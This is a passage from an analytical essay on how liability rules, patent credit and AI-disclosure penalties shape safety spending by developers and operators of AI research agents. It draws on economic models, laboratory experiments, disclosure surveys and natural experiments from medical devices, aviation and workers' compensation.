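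In the fourth row, the company's expected payment without the checks is 30% × 2% × $200 million, or $1.2 million. With the checks, it is 60% × 1% × $200 million, also $1.2 million. The checks halve the chance of harm, but the logs double the chance that harm is traced to the company, so the company saves nothing on liability. The patent gain alone does not cover the cost of the checks. If the logs raised the chance of tracing to 90%, the company's expected payment would rise by $600,000 even though its agent had become safer.

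Under a negligence rule, the company in the last row would run the checks it would otherwise skip, because a careful company owes nothing, however easily victims can trace the harm. But if courts wrongly found a careful company negligent more than about one time in six, it would skip the checks again.

The third row also depends on the same spending producing both patent evidence and safety records, because credit encourages safety spending only where the two overlap. A chemist's dated notes, which contain little about safety, might cost only $500,000 by themselves. The company could then pay for the notes to get the $2 million patent gain and skip the other checks, which would cost $2.5 million and save it only $2 million.

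Credit can also work against safety. If the agent did all the inventing and the records cut the patent's chance of survival from 80% to 78%, the $2 million loss would cancel the liability saving in the second row. The loss grows with the value of the discovery, and for a $1 billion patent it would be $20 million, far more than anything liability contributes here. The company could also lose the patent if a rival filed first during a month of extra checks.

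Courts could adjust damages so that keeping better logs doesn't raise the amount a company expects to pay. Under the rule in Shavell's survey, if victims succeed only a fraction *q* of the time, a court should multiply the damages by 1/*q*. For a $50 million harm, a company whose victims succeed 30% of the time would pay about $167 million when it lost. A company with better logs, whose victims succeed 60% of the time, would pay about $83 million. Each would pay an average of $50 million per harm, so neither would gain by keeping poor records. The rule would not help with a $500 million harm if the company had only $200 million, because the ordinary damages would already exceed what it could pay.

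### Should the developer or the operator pay?

The formula changes when a drug company licenses the agent, because the drug company, not the developer, then owns the patent and faces most of the lawsuits.

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model this split with an expert, such as a doctor or an engineer, who chooses between a safe course and a risky one. The risky course benefits the expert, but in bad conditions it harms someone else by more than the expert gains. An AI system advises the expert on whether conditions are bad, but when it hallucinates, its advice is no better than chance.

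The developer can invest to make hallucinations rarer, but customers can't see how much it invests. The expert can pay to check the advice, which exposes some hallucinations and never raises a false alarm. A bad outcome also hurts the expert's reputation, whoever pays the compensation.

If the operator (here, the expert) is liable, it checks when it should and takes only the risks worth taking. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because it never pays for a mistake and cannot charge more for an improvement that customers can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but less than would be best, and the operator may stop checking because someone else will pay for the errors. An operator with a reputation to protect may instead become too cautious and refuse to use an AI system that it would have used, with checks, if it had been liable itself.

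The better rule depends on how reliable the technology is. Operator liability can be better only while checking is worthwhile and liability makes operators do it. Once AI systems are so reliable that checking is pointless, developer liability is better because it still encourages improvement. Applying the paper's formulas to the numbers in its illustration puts the switch at a reliability of about 65%. Those numbers are also invented, so the result shows only that developer liability can become the better rule while a liable operator would still check.

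De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the developer pays if the operator checked the advice, and the operator pays if it did not. Operators then check too much, sometimes only to make the developer pay. The compromise also requires proof that a check took place, which would give operators a strong reason to keep logs. If the two split the damages instead, a larger share for the operator makes it check better but makes the developer invest less. With no liability at all, operators are careless and developers do not invest.

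If operators become better at spotting hallucinations, the developer may let accuracy decline because it expects them to catch its mistakes. If customers could see how accurate an AI system was, operator liability alone would give both the developer and the operator the right incentives, since customers would pay for a better product. Reliable independent tests could therefore partly replace developer liability.

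The law on the liver drug is close to operator liability. The model predicts that the drug company would check the agent's work sensibly, but that the developer would not build an alarm for toxic readings unless it could prove to customers that the alarm worked. This prediction calls for some caution because the model assumes that both companies can pay for any harm, the developer has no competitors and nobody receives a patent. The checks in the model also detect only hallucinations, whereas the agent misjudged the importance of a real liver reading.

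### Safety as something customers pay for

Even without liability, developers might invest in safety if their customers wanted it enough. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies an AI model to several competing firms. When a safety accident happens, the firms lose reputation or pay fines, while the developer loses nothing directly.

The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then negotiates a fee for using the model, decides whether to add its own safety training, and competes for consumers. More training data makes accidents rarer, but each extra piece of data helps less than the last. The developer's training benefits every firm that uses the model, though its data may suit a particular firm's work less well than the firm's own data.

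Competition generally makes the firms invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each hopes to take business from its rivals. The developer may invest too little, because it receives only part of the value it creates. Suppose an improvement costs the developer $6 million and is worth $10 million to its customers. If bargaining gives the developer half of that value, it receives $5 million and loses $1 million. The customers would be better off if they paid for the improvement together, but they negotiate separately.

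Having more customer firms can solve this problem, since the developer earns money from all of them on one investment. With enough customers, the developer may invest so much that the firms invest nothing themselves. Subscriptions also lead to more safety investment than per-use fees, which discourage firms from using the model.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard, whether for the developer's model or the firms' products, never lowers total safety investment, but a strict one can drive the developer out of the market or stop firms from using AI. Higher fines for accidents increase safety investment and reduce profits. Subsidies increase both safety investment and profits, but the public pays for them. The results are similar in an extension where the developer is liable for accidents.

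This model fits a chatbot that gives customers bad advice better than it fits an agent that designs a dangerous compound. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, treats the competing firms as alike and assumes that regulators enforce every rule perfectly. The main welfare measure also omits harm to consumers from accidents. The most useful result for research agents is about bargaining: if a few large drug companies negotiate separately with a developer, they might all pay too little to get the safer agent that they all want.

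### Does strict liability suppress useful research?

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues for negligence over strict liability because developers receive only part of the benefit their models bring. If they had to pay for all the harm, they would hold back models that society ought to want. In one example, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner uses the lessons to rob a crypto wallet. Strict liability would make the developer pay, although the same lessons help many honest people.

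Suppose releasing a research agent earns its developer $40 million, brings other people $100 million in benefits they don't pay for, and causes $60 million in expected harm. Society gains $80 million overall. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $20 million by releasing the agent, so it would keep the agent to itself. A careful developer would release it under negligence, because it wouldn't have to pay for the harm.

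Without the $100 million, however, strict liability is the better rule in this example, because releasing the agent would do more harm than good and a careful developer would still profit from it under negligence. Much of the dispute therefore depends on the size of the unpaid benefits. These could be very large if the agent publishes its discoveries. They would be smaller if the developer or its customers patented the results and charged high prices, since they would then collect more of the value. Stronger credit therefore weakens this objection to strict liability.

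Gabriel Weil, another law professor, supports strict liability for a different reason. He argues that negligence focuses on missing precautions, so it can't deal with an AI system that does something nobody could have predicted or prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a system despite such a danger can itself be careless, and that a jury would be unlikely to accept unpredictability as an excuse. Weil also thinks victims will struggle to prove that a missing test would have prevented their injury, because nobody can trace an AI model's reasoning. Ramakrishnan expects courts to relax the burden of proof, as they have in other difficult cases. If courts treat such releases as careless and relax the burden of proof, negligence will cover most of the harms that worry Weil. Otherwise, a developer could cause a great deal of harm without paying for it.

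The two positions are closer on obvious malfunctions, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to commit suicide. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction itself, as a court might when a self-driving car runs a red light, and is open to a narrow form of strict liability for such cases. Ranking one odd liver reading too low probably would not count as an obvious malfunction.

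### Does liability discourage developers from finding risks?

Ramakrishnan's most serious objection to both negligence and strict liability is that they may make AI developers less willing to look for dangers or tell anyone about them. Society relies on developers to discover what could go wrong because they have most of the expertise and information. But a developer that investigates a danger may create evidence that its product caused an injury and that the company knew this could happen. That evidence can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. Regulators require manufacturers of many other dangerous products to test them, but Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI.

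A developer might choose a riskier way to release its product because it leaves less evidence. The developer can log what customers do with a model on its own servers, but if it publishes the model's weights, victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used. A negligence rule offers some protection against this, because a court could find the choice of release careless. Strict liability does not, because the developer would pay nothing unless the victims could prove which model was responsible.

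Supporters of strict liability can answer that it makes knowledge less legally risky for a company, because victims do not have to show what the company knew. Ramakrishnan partly agrees, but notes that evidence of guilty knowledge would still tend to increase damages, and that evidence about what caused an injury becomes more costly to the company when causation is all a victim needs to prove.

Shavell's analysis of learning supports another reply to Ramakrishnan's objection. A company that expects to pay for any harm it causes benefits from finding the danger before the harm occurs. By that reasoning, developers have good reason to study the risk of a laboratory explosion, which everyone would notice and could probably trace. They have less reason to study slow or hidden harms such as liver damage, where the developer's own research might be the only proof. Ramakrishnan's objection is therefore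 strongest for harms that victims can't easily trace on their own.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could also impose extra damages on a developer that failed to investigate or disclose a harm, or that never hired independent experts to look for risks of that kind. In the formula, this would offset the cost of raising *q*, since a developer that avoided looking would pay more whenever victims did succeed. But a company already facing bankruptcy would ignore the extra damages. Another of the proposals would extend liability beyond the company's assets by making its directors personally liable after a catastrophe if it had not employed independent investigators.

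### Harms too large for any liability rule

The choice between negligence and strict liability matters less for the largest harms. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has $5 billion in assets and could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety programme would cost $10 million and cut the risk from 2% to 1%. An advanced one would cost $50 million and cut it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one would cost $200 million and cut it to 0.1%. The comprehensive programme is best for society, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one but reduces expected harm by a further $800 million.

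Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic programme, which would cost it $10 million plus an expected $50 million in damages, or $60 million in total. The advanced programme would cost $75 million in total and the comprehensive one $205 million.

A negligence rule can give the developer a reason to do more, as Ramakrishnan argues. If courts required the advanced programme, the developer would spend $50 million on it and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million it would otherwise face. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, breaking the rule would cost the developer less than following it. It would go back to the basic programme, so the stricter standard would produce less safety. Doing nothing would cost this developer only $100 million on average (2% of $5 billion), so liability for compensation can't give it a financial reason to spend $200 million.

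The threat of bankruptcy can even encourage recklessness. A developer that has already caused a disaster might take bigger risks during the lawsuit, hoping to earn enough to survive. If the gamble failed, the developer would lose little more than it was going to lose anyway. Ramakrishnan worries that a developer in this position would race even faster to build more powerful AI.

Shavell notes that safety regulation, unlike liability, does not depend on a company's ability to pay for the harm. Liability's advantage is that victims often know how they were hurt when the government doesn't. That advantage is weak for research agents, because a patient with liver damage cannot see what happened in the laboratory. Liability is also expensive. By Shavell's account, the legal system spends a dollar or more for each dollar that reaches a victim.

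Ramakrishnan concludes that developers should have a legal duty to investigate the risks they create, and that officials or independent experts should have the power to check, before anyone is hurt, that they do. Developers would also have less incentive to stay ignorant, because they could no longer avoid creating evidence of those risks by choosing not to look.

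## Experiments and surveys on credit, blame and care

The economic models assume that a company works out its costs correctly and is motivated only by money. Researchers can test how people behave by paying volunteers to play a game in which taking care costs them a little and an accident costs someone a lot. If only the liability rule differs between groups, it probably explains any difference in care. Guerra and Parisi note that researchers have run only a few such experiments. None of those described here involved AI.

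### Care under three liability rules

*An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (Kornhauser and Schotter, 1990) found that participants took different amounts of care under strict liability and negligence, although in theory strict liability and a well-set negligence standard lead to the same amount. Under negligence, participants kept to the standard for 35 rounds, as long as it was not far above the best level of care. Under strict liability, they spent too much on care in the early rounds and too little in the last ones. A negligence standard gives people a target, which may explain the difference. Courts have not yet set such a target for developers of research agents.

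That experiment had no real victims, and every participant faced some form of liability. *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) added real victims and a group with no liability. In a laboratory in Jena, Germany, 192 students did sums to earn their starting money. The 180 who went on to the main game each had 40 units, worth about €6.70.

In each round, there was a 5% chance of an accident that would wipe out another student's money. Students could pay one unit, about 17 cents, for care that cut the chance to 1%. They all made this choice as the person who might cause the accident, and learned only afterwards whether they had been assigned that role or the victim's. Under strict liability, whoever caused an accident had to compensate the victim as far as their money allowed. Under negligence, they had to do so only if they had not paid for care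 in that round.

A purely selfish player would never pay for care without liability and would always pay under either liability rule. The students' behaviour was much less clear-cut:

| Average share of rounds in which students paid for care | No liability | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted for a selfish player | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Could compensate the victim in full | 47% | 68% | 69% |
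| Could not compensate the victim in full | 53% | 64% | 72% |
| Both groups together | 50% | 66% | 70% |

Liability clearly increased care, and the small difference between strict liability and negligence could easily be due to chance. But liability increased care much less than the theory predicts, partly because students paid for care in half the rounds even when they had no legal reason to.

The small stakes may also explain why liability had less effect than predicted. Under strict liability with the smaller harm, care cost one unit and saved 1.2 units on average, so the right choice was worth about three cents a round. Even in the most favourable case, negligence with the larger harm, it was worth at most 17 cents. A company deciding whether to spend $3 million on checks has far more reason to calculate carefully.

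Without liability, students who described themselves as more selfish paid for care less often, but this pattern disappeared under liability. Angelova and colleagues conclude that liability worked mainly by changing how selfish people behaved. If a company under pressure from its investors acts like a selfish student, liability might affect it more than it affected the average student. But each student would personally bear the cost of an accident, while a manager who refuses to fund a toxicity test may have left the company long before any patient sues.

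### Harm that the injurer cannot pay for

The students took about as much care when they could not fully compensate the victim as when they could. Shavell's theory also predicted that they would keep paying for care. Under strict liability, care was worth its price for anyone with at least 25 units to lose, and the students always had at least 35. The result is therefore not evidence against the judgment-proof problem, because the experiment did not test the situation in which that problem should appear.

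A better test would give some students only 22 units. Under strict liability, care would then save them 0.88 units but cost one, so a selfish student would skip it. Under negligence, care would save 1.1 units, so it would be worth buying.

*Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, by Jacob, Lambert and Garcia, reports an experiment in which two firms jointly caused a harm and could each spend money to reduce it. Participants took too little care when they could not pay their share of the damages. The experiment compared two rules for dividing the damages, and the better rule depended on how much each firm could pay relative to the other. This setup is closer to the case of a small AI developer and a large drug company that might share the blame for a bad medicine.

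A rule may also influence people when the penalty is too small to deter them. In *Laws and Norms*, Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet let participants choose actions that benefited themselves but could impose losses on strangers. Some participants faced a fully enforced liability rule, while others faced one enforced too weakly to make harmful choices unprofitable. Even weakly enforced rules made people give more weight to the strangers' losses, and strict liability seemed to have a larger effect than negligence. Perhaps people learn from the law what others expect of them. If engineers react the same way, liability could improve safety somewhat even at a developer that could never pay for a catastrophe.

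### Less credit for good results, full blame for bad ones

People may also separate credit from blame in everyday moral judgment. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argued in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* that people who use AI earn less credit for good results but can still get all the blame for bad ones. John Danaher, a co-author, explains that a person can deserve blame for an unintended harm simply because they were careless, while credit requires something more, such as effort or talent. Someone who uses an AI system puts in less effort and so earns less credit, but can still be blamed for carelessness.

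In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested part of this argument in 2023 with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who either wrote a blog post unaided, generated it with an ordinary language model, or generated it with a model trained further on Robin's own writing. Robin skimmed the post and published it, and it either helped many people or spread harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

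| Country | Change in credit when Robin used an ordinary model instead of writing unaided | Change in blame |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −25 points | +5 points (not statistically significant) |
| Britain | −19 points | +11 points |
| China | −12 points | −3 points (not statistically significant) |

A programming error spoiled the unaided condition in Singapore. Using AI reduced the credit Robin received in all three countries but did not significantly reduce blame in any of them, and British participants blamed Robin more when Robin used AI.

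The model trained on Robin's own writing restored most of the lost credit in the United States and Britain. In China it restored less than half, and that gain was not statistically significant. In all three countries, Robin's credit with this model was not significantly lower than for unaided work, perhaps because participants counted the effort Robin had put into the earlier writing. A drug company that trained an agent on years of its own laboratory data might similarly get more public credit than one that licensed a standard agent, regardless of patent law.

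Robin only skimmed the post in every version of the story, so Earp and colleagues did not test whether checking it would have earned Robin more credit or less blame. Knowing that would be more useful for safety. In the formula from the previous section, a lower reward reduces spending on checks only if the checks help the company keep that reward. Otherwise, less credit with the same blame would mostly discourage people from using AI or, as Earp and colleagues suggest, from admitting that they used it.

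### The cost of admitting AI use

Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in *The transparency dilemma* that people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, they ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, on tasks ranging from communication to data analysis and art. Trust fell even when the disclosure was reworded or compulsory.

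The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less* reports that people who use AI seem to lose even more trust if they are found out than if they disclose it. The two researchers do not know whether this penalty will fade as AI becomes more common. It might, because they attribute it to people seeing AI use as a departure from how such work is normally done.

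Not every study finds a penalty. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports that only some kinds of disclosure reduced readers' trust in news articles. Akpinar and colleagues showed machine-learning experts research abstracts written by people, written by AI, or written by people and edited by AI. Experts who knew how each abstract was produced rated all three kinds higher than experts who had to guess.

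Disclosing that an AI agent did the research may lower a paper's ratings more than disclosing AI help with writing. For *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and changed only the statement of AI use. Six AI models then reviewed the versions. Disclosing AI help with writing, coding or research made no significant difference to the ratings. Saying that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments lowered the ratings from three of the six models by between 0.1 and 0.5 points on a ten-point scale.

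A small drop in rating can decide whether a competitive conference accepts a paper. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer accepted the best 27% of papers and only one author disclosed using an agent. Reviewers that penalised agents rejected 8 to 18 percentage points more of the papers they had first accepted than they did when they simply reviewed them again. The disclosure also said that the authors had reviewed each step, so reporting human oversight did not remove the penalty. It may have reduced the penalty somewhat, but Leysen and colleagues did not test a disclosure without that assurance. They also did not test human reviewers.

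### Do people disclose honestly?

People who expect a penalty have a reason to hide their AI use, but it is hard to measure how many hide it. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked 208 participants whether they had used a tool such as ChatGPT to write descriptions. Thirteen said yes. The researchers then offered participants a $1 bonus for correctly predicting whether detection software would flag any of their descriptions as AI-generated, and 29 predicted it would. This suggests some had hidden their AI use, but a person who wrote every word might have expected the software to flag their work by mistake.

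Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, surveyed 338 university students about their own and their peers' AI use. The students reported much more use by their peers than by themselves, a gap of about 30 percentage points according to KQED. The students may have hidden their own use, overestimated their peers' use, or both.

Evidence from scientific journals supports the same conclusion. Leysen and colleagues report He and Bu's estimate that, for each journal paper that disclosed AI use in early 2025, roughly 40 showed statistical signs of it. Some researchers may have thought that using AI to correct their grammar was not worth disclosing.

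None of these studies directly tests whether people stay honest about using AI when credit is at stake. Researchers could test this by paying people for their work, secretly recording who used AI, and cutting the pay of anyone who admitted it, but no well-known experiment has done so. If fewer AI users admitted it as the pay cut grew, the penalty would be the likely cause.

Authors can also hide much of their AI use without lying. Participants in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) often saw disclosure as an honour system because nobody could verify it, and some planned to describe their AI use only in general terms. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) argues that authors are most tempted to hide AI use in important work, where they have the most credit to lose. An author whose first ideas came from a long exchange with an AI system may later describe that exchange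 as mere preparation.

### What a disclosure penalty would do to honest logging

Unlike a disclosure statement, a log can stay private until someone asks for it. A company could keep a full log of its agent's actions and publish only a vague statement. But if a court or journal later obtained the log, the contrast would look worse than the AI use itself. A company that intends to be vague in public therefore has a reason to record less in the log.

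Suppose a laboratory loses $100,000 worth of reputation if it admits an agent's role, and $250,000 if it hides that role and is exposed. If the chance of exposure is 10%, hiding costs $25,000 on average, so a laboratory that cares only about its reputation would hide the agent's role. If outside reviewers could inspect an automatic log, the chance of exposure might rise to 60%. Hiding would then cost $150,000 on average, which is more than admitting the role would cost. But a laboratory that could switch the log off would bring the chance back down to 10%. A disclosure penalty is therefore least harmful when the people who might lose credit don't control the log.

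The penalty may affect careful researchers less. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), people who were cautiously willing to disclose their AI use usually preferred to explain what they had done, because they feared a simple label would suggest they had done nothing. A detailed log could help a chemist who checked the agent's work by showing those checks. A chemist who left everything to the agent would have the strongest reason to avoid one, much as in patent law.

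Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences could require a statement of AI use without showing it to the AI reviewers who rate the paper. A laboratory could similarly give its agent's full log to a safety team that has no say over promotions or authorship. This would protect the scientists' reputations inside the laboratory, but the log could still hurt the company in a patent dispute.

### What scientists say about checking

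Scientists already seem to spend considerable time checking AI outputs. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that among those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Hall notes that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

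Scientists probably do most of this checking to make sure the outputs are correct, which they care about whatever the liability rules are. The checking is weaker evidence that they would look for harm to other people, such as liver damage years later.

Codreanu and colleagues also found that 41% of the scientists had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before. A growing backlog could make safety testing more expensive, because a robot that is repeating a toxicity test cannot test a new compound at the same time. If the delay costs the drug company $400,000 in lost progress, a test with a direct cost of $200,000 costs $600,000 in total. That is more than the $500,000 the test saved in expected injury claims in the earlier example, so liability would no longer be enough to make the company run it.

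Scientists' behaviour can differ from what they report. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists followed up on the AI output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request required greater expertise. But a follow-up could be a check on the output or a request for clarification or revision, and the chat records would not show whether a scientist repeated the calculation elsewhere.

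Researchers' views on disclosing AI use also differ from their practice. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, asked 109 computer scientists when researchers should disclose AI use. Respondents thought disclosure mattered most for research design and for work with little human involvement, and they expected authors to take responsibility for the result. The paper also analysed 13,867 disclosure statements from two conferences. The statements mostly mentioned polishing text and editing code, and in at least three quarters of those at each conference, authors did not accept responsibility for the AI-assisted work. Authors may be choosing to disclose the uses that reduce their credit least, or they may mostly use AI for polishing.

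None of these surveys asks inventors or AI developers why they keep logs or pay for oversight. If one did, managers might say they cared about safety when their main concern was a lawsuit or a patent. A researcher could try the indirect method that Ling and colleagues used with students, asking managers why other companies in their industry keep logs and comparing the answers with what they say about their own company.

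## What happened when other industries changed their liability rules

A change in liability law can cost companies millions of dollars, whereas volunteers in an experiment risk only a few euros. Economists have studied such changes in medicine, aviation and industrial work using natural experiments, in which a law or court ruling changes the rules for some companies or places but not for similar ones.

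Suppose a state makes AI developers liable for every laboratory accident their agents cause, and accidents there fall from 100 a year to 80. If accidents also fell from 100 to 90 in neighbouring states that kept the old law, about half of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, so the best estimate is that the law prevented ten accidents a year. This assumes that accidents would otherwise have followed the same trend in both places. Researchers can't prove that, but they can check whether the trends matched in earlier years. They can also run the same calculation on an industry the law didn't cover, where they should find no effect.

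### Doctors' liability and the inventors of medical devices

Many US states limit how much a court can award an injured patient for pain and suffering. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2016) used these caps to study how doctors' liability affects the invention of medical instruments. They counted patents by state and year from 1985 to 2005 and found that caps reduced medical-instrument patenting by about 14%.

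Doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make treatment less risky, and a cap weakens that demand. Supporters of caps had expected the opposite, because they thought fear of lawsuits made doctors avoid new technology. Consistent with the first explanation, patents fell most in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and hardly at all in dentistry. Patents on non-medical measuring instruments did not fall.

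The study counted patents rather than injuries, so the missing inventions might not have made patients much safer. The caps had no clear effect on the most valuable patents, as measured by citations from later patents.

Doctors are like the operators of research agents, and device makers are like the developers. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, operator liability does not make a developer invest in quality that customers can't see. Doctors' liability seems to have affected device inventors, but much of the effect came from inventors who were practising doctors and knew what would reduce the risk of a lawsuit. A drug company using a research agent would find it harder to judge whether the agent handles toxicity readings well.

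### When suppliers abandoned a market

Liability for medical implants, by contrast, led more and more suppliers of materials to stop selling to implant makers, including suppliers whose products had caused no trouble. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Many patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants.

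Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, the products that had failed, so that those failures would not distort the result. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials abroad. This makes it less likely that the decline happened because patients had lost faith in implants.

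DuPont could leave the market at little cost because implants were a small part of its business, and leaving did not harm its polymer research. In 1998, Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant. Patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting any injuries those devices would have caused.

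An AI developer that sells a general-purpose model to small biotechnology companies is in a similar position to DuPont. If one of those companies went bankrupt after a disaster, its victims would look for a richer defendant, such as the developer. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where suppliers might withdraw for this reason. A withdrawal might have another cause, though, since developers also restrict their models to prevent misuse, as Anthropic did with protein design.

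The 1998 exemption would be a poor model for research agents. DuPont sold a raw material and left the testing to the implant makers. A research agent may design the whole compound, and its developer can build in an alarm for toxic readings. Exempting the developer from liability would remove one of its reasons to build that alarm.

### Lawsuits delayed new devices, but later ones seem safer

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced mass lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average. During the lawsuits, a company was about 40% less likely to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new device of the type involved. The drop was about half as large for rivals making the same type of device. Companies did not apply less often for other types of device,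 and their applications returned to the earlier rate about two years after the lawsuits ended.

Devices that companies introduced during or after the lawsuits had fewer reports of injury and death, and such reports made up a smaller share of all problem reports. While the lawsuits lasted, the companies also filed more patents that mentioned safety. This is some of the best evidence that liability encourages safer design. But Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device, so they could not calculate how often each one caused harm.

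The delay may be partly a legal tactic. A redesign can make the original product look defective, so lawyers advise companies to be careful about changing a product during a lawsuit. An AI developer might likewise know how to stop its agent from dismissing odd liver readings, but hesitate to release the update while patients were suing over the old version. Because one agent may work for hundreds of laboratories, even a short delay could matter.

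### Fewer plane crashes after manufacturers' liability ended

Until 1994, American manufacturers of small planes could face lawsuits over any plane they had built. Congress then ended most claims over planes with fewer than 20 seats that were more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2008) used this change in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* to study how owners and pilots respond when they can no longer sue the manufacturer. The manufacturer had designed each plane long before it turned 18, so a sudden change in accidents at that age would have to come from how people used or maintained it.

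In a sample of 20,000 planes, the yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11%, from a base of 0.74%. In Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok gives the published version's figure of 13.6%. Owners retired old planes sooner, and pilots flew them much less at night. When Helland and Tabarrok ran the same test as if the law had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes found a drop of about 15%, but this could have been due to chance.

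Some of the improvement came from flying less, which is itself a loss. The study also can't show whether liability makes manufacturers design safer planes, because it covers only planes they had already built.

The result supports De Chiara and colleagues' prediction that operators may take less care when someone else pays for accidents. But pilots have an unusually strong reason to be careful because they may die in a crash. A drug company's managers don't face that risk when they approve a medicine, so they might respond less to a change in liability rules.

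Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by keeping old planes in use. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) found that manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and they blame this for a 90% fall in sales of new planes. They estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Other causes, such as the recession of the early 1980s, could explain some of the lost sales.

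Laboratories might likewise keep using an old research agent if liability made a safer one too expensive. A developer could prevent this only if it ran the old agent on its own servers and could switch it off.

### Safer factories and deadlier coal mines

Between 1911 and 1921, most US states replaced negligence claims against employers with workers' compensation, which pays without proof of fault but covers only part of lost wages. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) describes how the results differed between industries.

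One study of 26 states found that deaths from machinery fell, but a later analysis of the same data found a smaller drop that could have been due to chance. In coal mining, the death rate rose by 28%, according to a study of 23 states from 1903 to 1930. The study accounted for mining regulations, strikes and the use of cutting machines, but better reporting of deaths could explain some of the increase.

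Fishback and Kantor think the difference lies in how easily employers could supervise the work. A factory foreman could check on sixty men in about two hours, and a guard over a blade protected everyone who used the machine. Coal miners worked in scattered rooms underground and earned more if they dug faster. Some delayed propping up the roof, knowing that their families would now receive compensation if it fell. Mine owners would have needed many more supervisors to prevent this, and they found it cheaper to pay the claims.

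Later evidence is more favorable to workers' compensation. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, used data from the 1980s to estimate that fatality rates would be more than 20% higher without it. Every state had a compensation system by then, so they could not compare covered workers with similar workers who had no coverage.

Overseeing a research agent can resemble safety work in either kind of workplace. Software that blocks dangerous mixtures is like a guard on a machine, because the developer builds it once and it works in every laboratory. Having a toxicologist follow the agent's reasoning through hundreds of compounds is more like inspecting a mine. Strict liability would therefore probably lead developers to add automatic limits before anyone hired more reviewers. Those limits would help prevent explosions, but recognising the importance of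 the liver reading required a person.

### Why companies sometimes improve a product and sometimes leave

Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s and found that moderate liability costs were associated with more research spending, and very high costs with less. At the average cost, liability was associated with about 15% more research spending relative to sales.

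This comparison was not a natural experiment. Companies that do a lot of research may attract more lawsuits because their products are unfamiliar, which could produce the same pattern. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi (2012) acknowledges that cause and effect are hard to separate, and notes that industries with rapid technological change tend to have high liability costs.

Viscusi also cites Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who found that laws limiting liability were associated with 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000. Their figures covered all accidental deaths except those involving motor vehicles, so they are weak evidence about how companies design products.

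The other studies suggest why liability sometimes improves a product and sometimes drives its makers away. The device companies that faced lawsuits could redesign their products and depended on selling them, whereas DuPont had little control over the implants and earned little from them.

The same liability rule could lead a developer of research agents to invest in safety or to leave the market, depending on how much the agent earns. Suppose a developer expects $30 million a year in claims, and an alarm costing $10 million a year would halve them. If the developer earns $50 million a year from the agent before these costs, it makes $20 million without the alarm and $25 million with it, so it builds the alarm. If it earns only $20 million, it loses money with or without the alarm, so it is better off leaving the market.

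### How closely these industries resemble research agents

| Industry | Frequency of accidents | Ease of tracing the cause | Size of the worst harm | Safety standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | High | Moderate: patients usually know which device they received | Thousands of patients with the same faulty implant | Well developed |
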